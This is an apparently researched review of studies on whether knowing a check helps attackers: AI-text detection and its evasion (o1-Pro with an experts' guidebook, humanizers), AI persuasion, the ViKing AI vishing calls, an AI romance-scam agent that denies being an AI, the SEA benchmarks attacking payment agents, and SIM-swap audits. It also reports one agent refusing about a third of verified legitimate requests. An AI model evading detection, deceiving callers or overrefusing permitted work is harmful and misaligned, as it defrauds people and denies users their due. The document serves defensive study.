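Five people read the first batch of articles, half of which GPT-4o had written. Four of them rarely used language models or never used them for writing. These four caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 on average. The fifth reader edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience. Together with the fifth reader, these experts caught an average of 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the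 human ones.

Only the experts read the later batches, so nobody knows how the other four readers would have done against articles written to evade detection. Their accuracy was already low, but they could still catch well under half of the articles that a model has deliberately made to look human.

The second batch used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third used GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing. A majority vote of the five experts was right about every article in the first three batches. During the study, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and the fourth batch used its stronger version, o1-Pro. The majority vote misjudged one of the 30 articles in that batch.

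For the fifth batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to list the clues they looked for. They sorted the lists into a guidebook, with sections on topics such as vocabulary and tone, and examples of how AI and human writing differ. Then they gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that would evade a detector following the guidebook. The guidebook stands in for a published procedure, and the comparison is the fourth batch, which the same model wrote without the guidebook.

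| Who or what judged the articles | Caught when o1-Pro had no guidebook | Caught when o1-Pro had the guidebook | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | −3 points |
| All five experts, counted individually | 119 of 150 | 111 of 150 | +5 points |
| The weakest expert | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | +17 points |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | +10 points |
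| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 23 of 30 | 14 of 30 | +30 points |
| GPT-4o, judging by the same guidebook | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 | +77 points |

The last column shows how much knowing the procedure helped, which varies widely. GPTZero's catch rate fell from 76.7% of the AI articles to 46.7%, and the rate for GPT-4o with the guidebook fell from 80% to 3.3%. The catch rate of the experts' joint verdict did not fall. One expert caught nothing, but had already dropped to 16.7% on o1-Pro's ordinary articles, so the new model accounts for most of that failure and the guidebook for only the last five articles. The two batches covered different topics, so a change of two or three articles may have nothing to do with the guidebook.

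### Why the list failed and the panel held

GPT-4o used the same guidebook to look for clues that o1-Pro used to avoid them. In the theory's terms, this check had criteria but no key. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's poor performance, because it did almost as badly without the guidebook, falling from 56.7% to 6.7%. Binoculars, an open-source detector that uses no list of clues, also fell, from 73.3% to 6.7%. Using the guidebook evidently changed o1-Pro's articles in ways beyond the clues it listed.

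The experts relied on more than a list of signs. Across the study, 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary and 36% mentioned sentence structure, which a writer can change easily once someone points them out. But 24% mentioned originality and 22% mentioned quotations, often because everyone quoted in an article spoke in the same way. A model can be told that its writing is predictable and still be unable to fix it. When the experts correctly identified o1-Pro's articles, they cited vocabulary 57% of the time for the ordinary ones and 42% for those it wrote with the guidebook, so they relied on vocabulary less once the model had started to avoid telltale words. The guidebook articles often named real people, which made the articles more convincing, but the experts noticed a new sign in them, the use of titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists use them.

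A less reassuring explanation is that o1-Pro didn't follow the guidebook very well. Russell and colleagues found that the experts were still using much the same kinds of clues as before, which suggests that many of the listed habits had survived. If so, the model's limitations protected the panel, and a more capable model with the same guidebook might do better. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require a second writer that followed the guidebook closely enough for a careful human to find none of the listed clues.

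Pooling the verdicts clearly helped, because the majority vote caught all 30 guidebook articles even though the weakest expert let every one through. Catching each article required at least three of the other four experts to object. Those four missed zero, two, three and four articles. No two of them can have missed the same article, so their nine misses fell on nine different articles, each caught by a vote of three to two.

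The experts attended to different things, which makes shared mistakes less likely. One noticed the names that models favour, another how naturally people spoke in quotations, and another whether the article had a point and specific detail. But the panel could have got its perfect score without any special variety. If the three experts' misses were independent, two or more of them would miss the same article about once in 37. The chance of this never happening in 30 articles is about 44%, so a panel of the same quality could easily have missed at least one.

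The expert who failed had done well in the first three batches, catching 84 of 90 AI articles and wrongly flagging two human ones. The o1-Pro articles that came next used contractions and colloquial phrases, which the expert took for signs of a human author. Two thirds of this expert's explanations for the o1-Pro batch mentioned formality, as did five sixths for the guidebook batch, but none had in the two batches before those. An employer who had tested this person on ordinary AI text from 2024 would have hired them with confidence, yet one new model made their skill almost useless.

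The figures also give a rough idea of how well a model could predict this panel. An attacker might use a model to stand in for the reader and submit only the articles it passes. With the guidebook, GPT-4o would have approved 29 of the 30 articles, all of which the panel rejected. This isn't quite a test of prediction, because GPT-4o was asked to judge authorship, not to forecast what the experts would say, but it did have the experts' own account of how they decide. The model o1 caught 40% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles without the guidebook and 13.3% with it. As with the definitions that Chance and Chang supplied, more rule text sometimes made a model agree less with the people whose judgement the text described.

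### What five readers leave open

The panel's perfect score comes from only 30 articles, so a true pass rate of several per cent is quite possible. Even if one guidebook article in ten could fool the panel, it would catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

Few organisations have a panel of five experts. Each reading costs $2, so a panel costs $10 an article. Russell and colleagues consider manual review impractical for high-volume work such as forum moderation. A single expert picked at random would have passed 26% of the guidebook articles. Picking only from the other four, without the expert who failed, would have lowered that to 7.5%, but nobody had a reason to exclude that person before the o1-Pro test.

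The readers also had an unusually simple job. They were looking for AI text, and it made up half of what they read. A journal editor or a grants officer mainly wants to know whether the work is good, sees many honest submissions, and may not be thinking about authorship. In the guidebook batch, the experts wrongly flagged human articles in 11 of 150 readings, up from 5 of 150 in the previous batch, and one reader made seven of those 11 errors. The majority vote cleared every human article in both batches. A lone reader who becomes suspicious because models have learned to evade the known signs may start rejecting honest submissions.

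In other respects, the experiment made the readers' task easier. The articles were short, professionally edited American non-fiction, a genre with a recognisable style, so a model's departures from it can be easy to see. A payment justification or a reply to a moderator offers fewer chances to get the style wrong. o1-Pro also got only one attempt per article and wasn't told how its earlier attempts had fared, whereas a real author can redraft after each refusal. The model dates from late 2024, and newer models may not share the habits that gave it away.

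### Newer models, software and human judges

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the same two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on text from a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. They had the model produce three versions of each of 642 academic paper abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Among abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram missed 13.5% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38.4%. When Karr and colleagues ran the texts through a commercial humanizer, a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors, both detectors missed more than 96%.

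Pangram did much worse here than on the guidebook articles, where it scored 27 out of 30, although the texts were different and the humanizer is a product designed to fool detectors. No human readers took part, and a rewrite that fools a detector may still look odd to a chemist. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning.

In the study, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of existing abstracts that a model had only polished, and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 49%, depending on the period. Many institutions allow this kind of polishing. An author who openly used AI for light editing was therefore far more likely to face an accusation than one who had a model write the abstract and then disguised it. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score alone shouldn't count as proof of misconduct.

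Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, used human judges but gave the writers a warning instead of a list of criteria. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help. Tabach told 12 of them that an AI detector would analyse their submissions, but not what such a detector looks for. Judges compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's and chose the one they thought a human had written. They didn't know that both writers had used a chatbot. Over 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

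This is weak evidence that knowing a check exists helps slightly even when its criteria are secret. Tabach's significance test treats all 1,999 choices as independent, but they concern only 41 pieces of writing, and a few that happened to read well could account for most of the difference. Tabach also found no difference between the two groups in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other feature of the text, and most of the submitted text in both groups matched the chatbot's replies word for word. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the warned writers did to make their pieces seem more human.

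Karr and colleagues show that current tools beat detection software, and Tabach shows that people are poor at telling one AI-assisted text from another. Both results make it risky to assume that the 2025 panel's perfect score would hold today. They don't measure how far it would fall, because neither study gives a 2026 model the readers' criteria and tests its writing on those readers.

### Wikipedia's public checklist and the Humanizer plugin

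Wikipedia's volunteers have published a procedure of this kind. Their field guide, *Signs of AI writing*, lists dozens of habits, with phrases to watch for and examples from real articles. They present it as advice, not policy, and the rules let reviewers delete a page on the spot for only a few unambiguous signs. The volunteers also saw the danger of publishing the list, and they ask editors not to treat the signs as the problem to be fixed, because "that could just make detection harder".

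In January 2026, the programmer Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Chen openly says the plugin is based on Wikipedia's guide. It tells the model to search a text for the habits listed in the guide and rewrite them. Another agent program, Hermes Agent, now installs a version by default, so some users have the checklist without having looked for it.

A Tech Brew reporter tried the plugin on a passage of about 50 words for *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder*. The reporter thought the result still sounded unnatural, and GPTZero rated it as 100% AI-written. The plugin also reported that it was replacing the dashes, but it left them in. This fits the suspicion that o1-Pro didn't fully follow its guidebook, but a single trial on such a short passage is weak evidence, and no Wikipedia reviewer judged the result.

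The plugin's effect on Wikipedia's editors is hard to determine because they notice only the drafts that still show signs of AI. A draft that Humanizer has cleaned up successfully looks like any other. A useful test would mix humanized and unaltered AI drafts into a reviewer's normal workload and compare how many of each got through. Without such a test, a fall in the number of AI drafts that reviewers catch could mean either that fewer were submitted or that more were successfully disguised.

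Wikipedia's editors probably vary as much in their ability to detect AI text as the readers Russell and colleagues hired, and Wikipedia has no panel of proven experts to check every draft. The guide warns editors not to rely too much on their own judgement, and cites a study of German theses in which people recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

A public checklist also goes out of date, which makes it less useful both for detecting AI writing and for evading detection. Chatbots in 2022 and 2023 often mentioned the date of their last training update, a sign the guide now lists under historical indicators. By October 2026, its list of the most common signs included stray formatting code, vague claims of connection, and edit descriptions that dwell on compliance with Wikipedia's policies. That last habit seems to come from too much exposure to the rules. Tech Brew argues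 that plugins like Humanizer could create a new sign of AI writing if chatbots all receive the same instructions about what to avoid.

Wikipedia's editors accepted a policy on 20 March 2026 against using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still use them to copy-edit their own writing and to translate from Wikipedias in other languages. The ban came two months after Humanizer, but the stated reasons don't connect the two. The policy's stated reason is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's core rules on content, and 404 Media quotes a description of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports of AI-related problems. That complaint is about the volume of reports, which AI can cause without evading anyone.

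Because of the ban, reviewers don't have to argue about whether a particular AI-written article is acceptable, but they still have to recognise one. Since late September 2026, the editing software has warned people who paste in text that carries hidden data from a major chatbot. The guide also suggests asking editors to explain their choices. An editor who gives a wrong web address by accident can usually supply the right one or quote the passage they had in mind.

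Checking an article's sources is a more direct test of Wikipedia's standards than checking its style. Wiki Education, a non-profit organisation that helps students and academics contribute to Wikipedia, checked the sources of articles from its own programmes that Pangram had flagged. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that in most of these articles, the cited sources failed to support nearly every sentence that had a citation. A plugin that removes telltale phrases leaves those false citations in place, so a reviewer who opens the sources would still find them, even if the prose sounded human. But this takes far longer than skimming for suspicious words. Wiki Education's staff spent much more time cleaning up the articles than the contributors had probably spent creating them.

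## Experiments on AI persuasion and AI-run phone scams

Moderators and journal editors can judge a text without speaking to its author, but help-desk agents and managers often deal with the requester directly, by phone or in a chat. A persuasive requester may talk them into skipping a check, such as a callback. Persuasion could therefore work even where knowing the procedure gives an attacker almost no advantage.

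Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion on a political question, which is less relevant to help desks. A few measure quiz answers, donations or the disclosure of invented company secrets.

### Winning by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 language models and 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which a model argued for an assigned side. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the AI, opinion moved 9.4 points more than in the control group.

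The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about the listener's experience, also did worse. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the versions tested.

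When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue using information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a Llama model told to fabricate information made more of them without being more persuasive.

Training, like instructions, made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. An attacker can run a model of that size on a laptop, where no developer can monitor or block its use.

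The 2025 experiments compared models with one another, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Effects in the table are again points on a 100-point scale, but here they are measured against a chat about something non-political.

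| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

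Limiting the AI's speed and reply length reduced its lead more than coaching its opponents did. Without limits, the AI answered within a second and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

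The AI's lead over humans in text may be much smaller in a phone call, because a listener needs time to hear 300 words and a human caller loses no time to typing. This is an inference, since all these conversations took place in text. It should reassure telephone gatekeepers only a little, because the slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and the human callers a criminal could otherwise use are usually much less skilled.

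The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Staff who judge requesters by how honest or well informed they sound would have little protection against fluent false claims.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to give money. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered 2,888 people a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. However, giving part of a small windfall to a respected charity is an easy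 request to agree to.

Opinions largely returned to where they had started. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would matter to a campaign, but it matters less for impersonation because an impostor needs a help-desk agent to stay convinced only for the few minutes a password reset takes.

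### Persuading people who lose by agreeing

Someone who changes their mind about a tax policy in a survey loses nothing, but a gatekeeper who believes an impostor may have to answer for the mistake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the gatekeeper's situation by paying both quiz takers and human persuaders. The 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The 354 human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

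Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9%. The deceptive questions matter more here, because an impostor always argues for the wrong answer. People working alone got 29.8% of questions wrong. Deceptive humans raised the error rate to 37.6%, and Claude raised it to 44.9%, about twice the increase. Most people still gave the right answer, even though Claude's messages were about five times as long as the humans'.

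Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost roughly one point with each further question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite a deceptive argument then followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop when the deceiver was human. Quiz takers could learn this way because they sometimes knew the answer themselves. A help-desk agent seldom knows who is really calling, and an attacker can call a different agent next time.

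Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, which was not clearly more persuasive overall than the earlier human persuaders but was better at deceiving people. They suspected that the models did well because they sounded certain, since Claude used more absolute words, such as "completely", than humans did. But in the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still outperformed them, so the amount of information it gave is a likelier explanation.

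*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). The choice of model, the form of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, although the number of studies was small. Because the average combines weak and strong set-ups, it is a poor guide to how persuasive a frontier model can be with no limit on length.

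### Knowing the listener

Researchers have often varied what a persuader knows about the listener, the closest this literature comes to varying an attacker's knowledge. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to ten-minute written debates against another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

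With those details, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without them. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. Without the details, its lead was not statistically significant. Having the details did not measurably help human debaters. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't use the long, fact-filled replies that worked well in the later experiments.

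The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error that raised the P value for this comparison from 0.04 to 0.07, and they now advise caution in crediting the advantage to personalisation alone. In the much larger 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The three methods they tried, including training on personal data, gained 0.4 points on average and never more than one.

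Personal data can still do harm at a help desk. The debaters in Salvi's study used it to choose arguments, but an impostor can use it to pass knowledge-based verification without any persuasive skill.

### ViKing and the 240 secretaries

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, an AI system that talked to people by phone. It was built from commercially available services. One turned the other person's speech into text, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, and a voice generator spoke it. The study is now a historical benchmark, since newer models and voice generators have replaced every part of that system.

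The 240 participants, recruited online, played a secretary at an invented company called Innovatech Solutions. They had the company's public details and some confidential ones, and received three calls from ViKing in random order. In two of the calls, the caller had a harmless purpose, such as delivering a parcel. In the third, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password. Nobody told the participants that the callers were machines.

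Figueiredo and colleagues ran the experiment four times, with 60 new people and stricter instructions each time. The first group was told only to act professionally. The second was also told that secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers. The third received examples of such information, including direct phone numbers and passwords. The fourth watched a video explaining that criminals had already attacked Innovatech by phone and that employees were responsible for protecting its data.

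In total, 124 people (52%) gave ViKing what it requested. The breakdown is calculated from the researchers' count of failed attempts, with 20 people in each cell.

| Instructions | Executive's number | Social security number | Username and password | All 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| General warning | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
| Examples of confidential information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
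| Examples, and news of earlier attacks | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

The general warning made people more careful with passwords and social security numbers, but hardly anyone applied it to the executive's phone number. Disclosures of that number fell, from 17 to 8, only when the instructions named direct numbers as confidential. This drop accounts for nine of the twelve disclosures that adding examples prevented. People may not have thought of a phone number as secret. Each cell had only 20 people, so the details are shaky, but they suggest that a procedure should name the things staff must protect. An attacker who read such a list would also learn what the company considers valuable, although most criminals could guess that it includes passwords.

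Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 never refused. They said they weren't authorised and offered to pass the caller to a colleague, or asked for the request by email, and ViKing then hung up. A real attacker might have sent the email. Still, these people stopped the call without having to decide whether the caller was lying, and a callback lets a gatekeeper do the same.

Figueiredo and colleagues found that disclosure was less likely in longer calls and suggested that time helps people notice a deception. But ViKing ended a call once it had the information, which makes successful calls shorter and would explain the data equally well. The cost figures are more robust. An attempt cost about 39 cents in computing and telephone services, or 50 cents per disclosure from the least warned group and $1.16 from the most warned. At those prices, even a pass rate of a few per cent could pay,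 as long as what the caller obtains is worth more than a few dollars.

The percentages themselves don't carry over to real offices. Participants were guarding invented secrets for a fictional employer and had no job to lose. They may also have felt that answering the callers' questions was the task. Of the 1,099 people who signed up, 781 left without submitting anything. Most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to the calls, but those who remained were an unusually willing group. No human caller tried the same thing, so there is no way to tell from the 52% whether ViKing was any better than an ordinary fraudster.

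### Recognising a machine

After Figueiredo and colleagues told participants that the caller, ViKing, was an AI, 82% said they had noticed this at once or after a few exchanges, though some of that may be hindsight. Many mentioned the voice, and others complained that ViKing paused too long before answering, usually for about two seconds, or interrupted them while they were looking something up. Those are faults of one system built in 2023 and 2024, so the 82% is a poor guide to how often people would recognise a current synthetic voice.

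Recognizing the AI did little to protect people, a finding that may hold up better over time. Of the 240 people, 197 noticed the AI and 124 disclosed something, so at least 81 did both. Some may have noticed only after disclosing the information, since each person took three calls. But many legitimate businesses use artificial voices, so an employee who recognizes one still has to decide whether to answer the caller's questions.

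Text experiments also show that people who spot an AI do not necessarily resist it. In the GPT-4 debates, participants who faced the AI identified it about three times in four. Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed it was human. This is only a correlation, and losing the argument may have caused the belief, but the finding does not support the idea that people discount whatever a machine tells them.

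More realistic voices may still make AI phone scams more effective. ViKing's victims rated its voice as somewhat more realistic than the other participants did, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and people who had just given away a password had a reason to remember the caller as convincing. A help desk that relies on staff to hear whether a caller is an AI depends on a flaw in synthetic voices that voice companies are working to remove. A callback rings the account holder's phone whether the caller is a person or a program, so it works even if staff can't hear the difference.

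### A week of friendly messages

Phone scams have to succeed within minutes, but in romance-baiting scams criminals build up a relationship over weeks before they bring up an investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied these scams in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They first interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one compound of around 300 staff, about 87% only made contact and built trust, using scripts and playbooks. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and syndicates left the final demand for money to senior staff.

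The researchers then tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. Participants, who believed they were in a study of online relationships, agreed to message two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent waited a few minutes before answering, made small typing errors, went offline at night and denied being an AI. Both strangers followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

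Participants complied with the AI's request 46% of the time and with the human's 18% of the time. They also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another found the exchange "almost addictive".

Only 22 people finished the study, so those percentages represent ten people and four people. Every participant received both requests, so the statistical test depends on how many people obeyed one partner but not the other. The difference of six people is significant at the 5% level in an exact test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The trust ratings are stronger evidence, with a P value of 0.007 for the overall score.

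Other features of the design could have produced part of the gap. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, under different pretexts, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The humans had six hours of training and sent their messages as part of a university job. They lacked the experience of professional scammers and, unlike many of them, were not working under coercion. The participants came from the same university's community and networks. Ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest, and people who enjoyed the conversations less may have been more likely to leave.

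The study is more relevant to gatekeepers with continuing relationships, such as a finance manager who deals with the same supplier every month or an editor who corresponds with an author, than to help-desk agents, who rarely exchange messages with one caller for a week. Building up this kind of relationship takes a human fraudster a great deal of time, but an AI can keep up hundreds of them while it waits for the right moment to ask.

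### When the target is itself an AI agent

Two benchmarks from November 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, vary what the attacker knows. The targets are AI agents that handle a user's payments, messages and files, and so decide on requests that a person might otherwise have judged. In both benchmarks, a language model plays the attacker and talks to the agent over many turns, in simulated apps with simulated money. An attack succeeds if the agent transfers funds or releases sensitive information.

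*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on up to 320 tasks. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven mostly newer models on 608 tasks and let the attacker send forged images, documents, websites and videos. Both used four levels of difficulty, and *Multimodal-SEA* reports the average success rate at each.

| Level | Attacker's knowledge of the user | Independent verification | Attack success in Multimodal-SEA |
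|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | Available | 16.3% |
| 2 | Basic details | Available | 18.2% |
| 3 | Rich, such as transactions and medical records | Restricted | 19.9% |
| 4 | Rich | Accomplices confirm the attacker's story | 27.4% |

The step from level 1 to level 2 comes closest to changing only what the attacker knows. It added 1.9 percentage points, or about 20 successes in 1,064 attacks, which could easily be chance. The largest rise came when accomplices were added. Someone who checks a story by calling a number the caller supplied is in a similar position, because the confirmation comes from the same side as the request, so a callback has to use a number already on file.

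In the earlier benchmark the sharp rise came at level 3, and He and colleagues attribute it to the loss of verification. But the attacker also learns much more about the user at that level, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The models also carried out only about 15% of the checks available to them on average, and it isn't obvious why losing checks they rarely used should make such a difference. The newer paper is more careful, noting that scripts and supporting material also change between levels, so no single factor explains the differences.

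Checking more didn't always help. Across 86 level-3 scenarios, forged material raised attack success from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the agents' verification rate rose from 54.7% to 65.1%. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol paid for a holiday offer after seeing matching details in a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website, all of which the attacker had made. An accounts clerk who compares a forged invoice with a forged contract can make the same mistake.

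Written rules had a large effect on some models. Five safety rules cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol from 34.8% to 10.8% on the Chinese tasks, although the model became worse at pointing out which material was fake. It could refuse a request without recognizing the deception, like the secretaries in the ViKing experiment who asked for an email. Claude Opus 5 complied in only 7.1% of attacks, the lowest rate among the seven models, but its caution also led it to refuse 32.1% of legitimate requests even though they had been verified as genuine.

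The benchmark numbers don't transfer to human staff. An agent can look up a contact in seconds, while a check takes longer for a person with a queue of callers, so agents and staff have different reasons to skip one. Staff also have to learn and remember a new rule, which can be given to every copy of a model at once. Because those copies share weaknesses, an attack that works on one is likely to work on the others, whereas a fraudster who gets past one employee may fail with the next. The most important limitation for studying procedure knowledge is that the attackers in these benchmarks knew varying amounts about the user's life, but no benchmark varied whether they knew how the agent would check a request.

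### The comparison nobody made

Researchers in the human studies also never varied whether the persuader had read the procedure that the target was supposed to follow. They varied the persuader, the instructions, the personal data, the speed of the replies and the warnings given to the target. Most of these studies had no procedure to read, and the participants were mainly online volunteers giving an opinion or playing a part. Contests in which people phone real companies are closer to the conditions staff face at work, and recorded vishing cases are closer still, but neither is a controlled experiment.

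In a direct test, an AI caller would phone trained agents who follow a written procedure. In half of the calls, chosen at random, the AI would have read that procedure beforehand. The test would need to be much larger than the ViKing experiment. If a third of calls succeed when the AI hasn't read the procedure, the test would need about 370 calls in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point advantage from reading it. With groups of 60, like ViKing's, it could reliably detect only an advantage of about 25 points or more.

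Such knowledge might have helped in one of the ViKing calls. A participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name. ViKing invented a name and a history of meetings, and the participant ended the call. A caller who had expected the question could have looked up the answer or avoided a story that prompted it.

The persuasion results also suggest which gatekeepers are most vulnerable. A manager who approves payments based on written arguments of any length gives an AI the conditions in which it beat every group of humans. Requiring short justifications might remove some of that advantage, judging by what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI's replies, but nobody has tested this on real approvers. A help-desk agent whose software won't issue a new password until the registered device responds is less vulnerable, because even an agent who is completely persuaded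 can't skip the check.

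## Tests and records of staff at work

In a SIM swap, an attacker gets a phone carrier to move a victim's number to a SIM card that the attacker holds, and then receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes. For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues had research assistants call American carriers and ask for swaps. They found that in 2019, agents at some carriers could move a number without checking who was calling, and no software stopped them. They also examined 145 websites that send login codes to phone numbers, and found 17 where control of the number could be enough to take over an account.

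### Fifty calls to five carriers

Lee and colleagues opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five carriers and used each account for at least a week to build up a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service about each account, told the same story about a faulty SIM card, and asked to move the number to a new one. They played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. The carriers first heard of the study in late July, so their customer service agents handled the calls as ordinary work.

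Agents asked for personal details such as a date of birth, account details such as the last payment, serial numbers of the phone or SIM card, and recently dialled numbers. They also asked for PINs, answers to security questions, and codes sent by text or email. Lee and colleagues considered only the PINs, passwords and codes secure. Four of the five carriers used at least one of these secure methods, but all five also accepted something weaker. A caller who failed the PIN got another question, and one right answer was generally enough, however many wrong ones came before it.

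The assistants obtained 39 of the 50 numbers.

| Carrier | Numbers moved, out of 10 | Caller knew recent calls | Caller knew last payment | Caller passed no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An outsider can influence a customer's recent calls and payments without logging in to the account, and so can know the answers to questions about them beforehand. Lee and colleagues consider this a more severe weakness than relying on personal details, which an attacker has to find.

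The audit happens to separate the two terms of the pass-rate formula. At the three large carriers, agents asked for proof on all 30 calls, and the assistants passed the check every time. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the assistants could not answer any of the questions, but agents still moved the number on 9 of 20 calls, a skip rate of 45%. With so few calls, the true skip rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68% at these two carriers, and as high as 10% at the large ones.

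This count treats agents who asked the questions but ignored the answers as having skipped the check. In *Security policy audits* (2022), the researchers recall that some agents forgot to ask and others went ahead after the caller failed the check. A reminder on the agent's screen might help with the first problem but probably not the second. Software that blocks agents from moving a number until the caller passes would prevent both.

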